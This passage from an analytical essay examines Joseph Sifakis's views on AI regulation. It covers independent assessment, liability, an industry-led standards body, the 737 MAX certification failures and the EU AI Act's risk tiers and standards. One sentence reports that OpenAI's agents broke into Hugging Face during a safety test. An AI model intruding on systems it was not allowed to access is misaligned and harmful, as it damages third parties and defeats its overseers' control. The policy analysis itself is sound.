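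He gave this in answer to calls for a slowdown, which he does not support as a way of making AI safe. Some of those calls came from the companies. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led body that could vet the most advanced models and slow the industry if necessary. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

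Sifakis earlier sounded more sympathetic to calls for a slowdown. In Science and Technology Daily's *Right Way to AI* (2025), an edited version of a Chinese interview, he defends petitions that urge caution, including one for a six-month pause on large models. He says that technology is outpacing regulation and that "we need time to assess impacts and establish frameworks". The two statements are compatible if he supported the pause only as a means of getting rules written, since without rules companies would still be judging their own systems when it ended.

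His alternative is closer to a slowdown than it looks. A ban on unsafe systems would delay deployment, in some fields for years, given how little he thinks anyone can currently prove about neural networks. But it would not restrict research, so it would not prevent harm done before a system enters use. For example, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

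Liability also has limits: it applies only after the harm, the victim has to trace the harm to the developer, and a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have. It should work reasonably well when a robotaxi hits a cyclist. It deters much less when the worst outcome would bankrupt the company many times over, because the company pays nothing for damage beyond what bankrupts it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. It announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025. A separate directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and requires victims to prove that a defect injured them, but not that anyone was at fault. This is much of what Sifakis wants for robotaxis.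 However, the directive compensates only private individuals, and only for products that are on the market or in service. A company attacked by an agent still under test would probably have to rely on national law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament see a gap here, for businesses as well as for citizens.

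Sifakis also told 吴 that companies which demonstrate agents finding flaws and organising attacks may be pressuring governments and the public in order to show how powerful their technology is. He called this a kind of *yaoxie*, roughly coercion or blackmail. He still accepts that groups of agents may find vulnerabilities in digital infrastructure better than people working alone, and that the cyber risk deserves attention.

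The charge is hard to test because it concerns motives. Companies do gain from looking powerful, and 李 reports fears that an industry standards body would shut out rivals, especially developers of open-source models. But the companies initially asked for a body with federal oversight, which fits poorly with an aim of intimidating the government. Some of the evidence of danger also comes from incidents that embarrassed the companies, and the European Commission is looking into several of these incidents. Whatever the companies' motives, a regulator would need to see these capabilities, preferably in tests that the companies did not design.

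### Assessors chosen by the industry

Sifakis told 吴 that regulators must be independent and that he opposes AI companies setting up "so-called" assessment bodies to judge their own products. He did not name one, but an obvious candidate was the standards body that the largest AI companies were working on. OpenAI had confirmed this work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

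According to 李, the body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The body is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and firms that deal with the public have to join. The AI body would have no such supervisor, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

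Company engineers also help write aviation's standards, so their involvement at that stage is not a serious flaw. But the FAA decides whether to accept the standard and whether an aircraft meets it. If the AI companies' body wrote the standards and a public authority made those two decisions, much of Sifakis's objection would no longer apply.

The companies' best argument is that they have the experts. Developers know where their systems are weak, and an outsider with a fixed list of tests may miss those weaknesses. 李 reports that some planners doubt whether the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the resources to test increasingly complex models. There are also few outside experts. The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though they had not yet approached everyone on it.

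An independent assessor can certify a system without knowing it as well as its developers do. The developers have to explain where the system is weak and produce the evidence, and the assessor has to judge whether that evidence supports their claim. Judging the evidence still takes expertise, but less than building the system.

The assessor also needs legal power. A company that invites an outside evaluator can choose what to show, and it can release the model whatever the evaluator concludes. An independent regulator would need the right to demand internal material and to stop a release.

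### Delegation and the 737 MAX

In aviation, which Sifakis uses as his model, the FAA lets employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* blames this arrangement, which it says effectively lets manufacturers certify their own products, for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

According to the House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of the software that pushed the nose down as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and the grade allowed the design to rely on a single sensor. Yet in a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented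 the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. Boeing later gave the software much more power over the tail, and key FAA officials did not know. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA had delegated work for decades while the safety record was very good, so delegation cannot be the whole explanation. The FAA lost control of the assumptions that determined the grade, and every later check depended on that grade. In December 2020 Congress barred the agency from delegating certain findings on critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about pilot behavior.

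This weakens the claim that aviation proves the value of independence, because the independence was partial. It also gives an AI regulator a way to use the companies' experts. Company staff can run tests and trace requirements, while the authority decides how bad a failure could be and what the people around the system can be expected to do about it. A self-driving car that hands control back to an inattentive driver raises nearly the same question as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

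### The cost of waiting

*Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports critics' warnings that regulation could stifle innovation, along with concerns about competition with China. The objection is stronger for safety technology, because people can die when it is delayed.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about 400 people die on 1% of those miles. If robotaxis could take over that 1% and halve the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 200 avoidable deaths. If they turned out to be twice as deadly as human drivers, approving them would cause about 400 extra deaths a year. An authority that doesn't know how safe robotaxis are therefore risks avoidable deaths even if it refuses to approve them.

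It can reduce the risk by starting with a small pilot. Over 10 million miles, the car that is twice as deadly would cause about 0.12 extra deaths on average, and injuries and minor crashes would give some warning before the fleet grew. California's sequence of permits works roughly like this. Read strictly, Sifakis's rule that unsafe systems must stay out of use could forbid even the pilot, since nobody can prove beforehand that the car is safe. But he told 吴 that operating in a limited area is a separate question from operating anywhere, which suggests that he would not forbid it.

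## Risk-based regulation and the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, covers AI in most industries. It takes a risk-based approach, regulating a system more strictly the more harm the system could do. Sifakis also wants scrutiny to rise with potential harm, and he publicly supported the Act while it was still a bill. But at about the same time, he complained that neither Europe nor the United States had found a realistic way to regulate AI safety.

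### The four tiers

According to its first recital, as reproduced on datenrecht.ch, the Act is meant to give the EU's internal market a single set of rules, promote the use of trustworthy AI, and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It is therefore partly a product safety law and partly a rights law, and its risk tiers combine the two.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring of citizens | Ban |
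| High risk | Safety component of a lift, software that ranks job applicants | Duties before and after sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, most deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost no duties |

A system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices. It also counts if its use appears on a separate list of eight areas, which include hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. (General-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT have their own rules.)

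The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control data quality, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Who does the checking

Before sale, a conformity assessment checks the system against these requirements. Under internal control, the provider checks its own documentation and quality management and then signs a declaration. Otherwise, a notified body carries out the assessment. This is an outside organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved.

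AI in medical devices and similar products follows the assessment procedure set by the law for those products. For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied European standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The example in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), recognising emotions from faces, is a biometric use.

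In the other seven areas, the provider uses internal control whether or not any standard exists. These areas include safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas and electricity, where a failure could kill people. So the Act, like the Commission's original proposal, lets providers certify some critical systems themselves, which Sifakis objects to. National authorities can still inspect these systems later and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This combination of self-certification and later enforcement resembles the American approach to cars more than the European one.

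### Late standards and new dates

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

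*Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond* (Hallensleben, 2026) describes the Act's rules for high-risk uses as "broad requirements only". Hallensleben chairs the committee that is supposed to supply the details through standards. The Commission originally asked for these standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026.

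One of them, EN 18286, had been published by August 2026, according to *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have* (2026), an interview with the AI standards specialist Willy Tadema. It covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its work, assigns responsibility and keeps records. A provider could follow it fully and still not know whether its system was accurate enough. The committee is covering accuracy and robustness in separate documents.

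The delay also pushed back the law's high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make their start depend on whether standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case they were not. The Commission was in effect conceding that providers would struggle to meet the requirements without the standards. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the resulting amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

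### What Sifakis has said about European rules

In his Vienna slides of 16 November 2023, Sifakis says that American and European authorities, despite many consultations and legislative efforts, had been unable to produce "a concrete and realistic regulatory framework to date". He wrote this before negotiators agreed on the Act on 8 December, so he could not have been judging the final law.

In the same slides, Sifakis complains that the criteria of "Responsible AI", among them fairness, transparency and accountability, are "difficult, if not impossible, to assess". He does not attribute the list to the Act, and it closely matches the principles that Microsoft publishes for its own AI. His reasoning is that anyone who claims a system has some property needs a rigorous method of validating the claim. This objection to vague criteria also applies to parts of the Act, but not to grading systems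 by risk.

Sifakis was also one of the six signatories of *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, by Ghezzi, Köszegi and colleagues. The statement is undated, but it describes the negotiations as in their "final crucial stage", which suggests November or early December 2023. The signatories compare the Act to earlier laws that made food, medicine and aviation safer. They warn that some member states want to make the rules unenforceable for powerful foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). That would leave only self-regulation by a few large companies. The signatories say self-regulation has already failed with social media and would fail again.

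They ask for the Act "as proposed by the European Commission and supported by the European Parliament". This wording is loose because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, and Parliament added them in 2023. The statement includes no method for measuring compliance.

Sifakis's latest comment on Europe is favourable. According to Jiemian News's paraphrase of a talk he gave on 20 October 2026, he criticised the United States for rejecting regulation and relying on self-regulation and the market. He said that China and the EU were trying to prevent harm, and he called for global regulation.

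Someone can support the Act because they prefer an enforceable law to company promises, and still doubt that its criteria are good tests.

Sifakis's appeal to the precautionary principle is harder to reconcile with risk-based regulation. In EU law, the principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has established it. Under the Commission's guidance from 2000, they should also act proportionately, weigh the costs of acting against those of not acting, and revise the measure as evidence comes in. Sifakis and Harel ask for something stricter in their April 2023 paper. Where computers take part in critical decisions, they write, "we must ensure that their judgment is safe and fair".

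Seven months later, Sifakis listed fairness among the criteria that may be impossible to assess. If developers must ensure fairness and nobody can assess it, computers have to stay out of these decisions. He may well accept that, since the Vienna slides advise against giving systems decision-making power unless we are sure that they use reliable information in an unbiased way. The Act is far more permissive. It allows a bank to use AI to decide who gets a loan once the provider has completed its own assessment.

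### A category is not a threshold

These remarks suggest an argument against relying on risk tiers. A tier is based on what a system is for and how much harm it could do, but whether the system is safe enough depends on how often it fails and in what way. To decide that, an assessor needs a measurable property, a method of testing it and a threshold. If the law supplies only the tier, two competent assessors can examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

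The Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. But it contains no figures, so each provider has to choose its own until a standard sets them.

Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices* explains that the EU's medical device rules apply alongside the Act. Under those rules, software that informs a diagnosis, such as software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, generally must be assessed by a notified body. This requirement also makes the software high-risk under the Act.

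Suppose the software detects 95% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 10% of the scans without one. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a bleed, it will miss 5 bleeds and raise 90 false alarms. Whether 5 misses are too many depends on how the hospital uses the software. If it only moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and a radiologist reads all of them, a miss means a delay. If the hospital uses it to dismiss scans that nobody then reads, the same miss could be fatal. Both uses fall in the same tier, although they require different limits on the error rate.

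The argument is right about the tier but weaker against the whole system of rules, because device law also requires clinical evidence and a judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks. A standard could make these requirements measurable, for example by requiring the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate to lie entirely above 90% on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Software that found 190 of 200 bleeds would pass, with an interval of about 91% to 97%, but 186 would be too few because the interval would start at about 89%.

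The evidence is statistical, as in a vaccine trial, and the hard part is choosing the 90% figure. That choice depends on how many bleeds radiologists miss and how much harm false alarms do, which computer science cannot determine.

Fairness can also be measured, but in several ways that can conflict. Suppose the software has the same error rates for two groups of patients, but 10% of those scanned in one group have a bleed and 20% in the other. An alarm will then be correct 51% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. As long as the software raises false alarms, the groups can't be equal on both measures. The Act doesn't specify which measure matters more, so someone has to decide. Still, "difficult, if not impossible, to assess" is too pessimistic for a case like this.

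The notified body is a weak point too, because manufacturers choose and pay it. One notified body certified the quality system of the French company PIP for years while PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

### How far the replies succeed

Like the Act, aviation grades systems by risk, but it gives each grade its own failure rate and objectives. The Act has a single high-risk tier, so providers of software that ranks job applicants have the same list of duties as providers of software that keeps a gas network safe, although they may adapt those duties to the system's purpose. Rushby doubts that meeting aviation's objectives achieves the failure rates, which makes aviation's advantage smaller than it looks.

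A better reply is that a general law should not contain technical thresholds, because they differ between products and go out of date. Galisai (2026) describes a workable division of labour in which general standards specify the process and the form of the evidence, while additions for each sector set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. People who know about brain scans would then set the limit for missed bleeds. This answers the objection in principle. But Galisai also lists immature evaluation practices among the reasons why AI is hard to standardise, and a standards committee cannot specify tests for properties that nobody knows how to test.

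Thresholds would also help with updates. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", so it has an incentive to regard its changes as minor. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that standard metrics for trustworthiness would make it harder to treat a substantial change as minor, because auditors could compare the system before and after. But it also says that the choice and weighting of the metrics depend on the context and the designer, so providers should have to declare and justify them.

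The most important reply is that the Act barely governs the systems that Sifakis talks about most. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A includes medical devices, lifts and toys, to which the Act's duties apply directly. Section B includes aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment, and under Article 2(2) only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in these products. The main effect is that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the aviation or vehicle laws.

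A flight controller or a robotaxi therefore still needs approval under its own sector's rules, even though the Act relies on internal control. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B too. For critical systems, European law as a whole is closer to Sifakis's certification model than the Act is on its own. The main exception is infrastructure such as gas and electricity networks, where the Act leaves the assessment to the provider.

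### Two opposite complaints from lawyers

Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach but that important parts of the Act do not follow it. In his view, the Act does not weigh risks against benefits, and it relies on fixed categories with little empirical evidence behind them. A harmless system can be classified as high-risk just because its use is listed. He thinks that guidelines, standards and later amendments can fix this. The technology industry welcomed his analysis. The industry association CCIA's press release *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) stresses overregulation and unjustified compliance costs.

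Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung have nearly the opposite worry. In *The European Union’s AI Act*, they say many key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or effective ways for people to seek redress. For instance, a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can often exempt it by documenting why it poses no significant risk.

Sifakis agrees with part of each complaint. Like Ebers, he wants regulators to weigh the risks of a use against its benefits, but he is much closer to Smuha and Yeung on who should judge the result. The two complaints are compatible, because the Act could cover fewer systems and require outside assessment for more of those that remain. That would suit Sifakis better than the current list, which treats hiring software and gas networks the same way.

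*The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* goes further and objects to the risk-based approach itself. It argues that EU data protection law started from people's rights, and that the move to grading risks weakens the protection of human rights. Sifakis doesn't make this argument about safety, which he judges by failure rates and evidence. But he reasons this way about human dignity, since he would prohibit deepfakes and impersonation outright, whereas the Act mostly requires them to be labelled.
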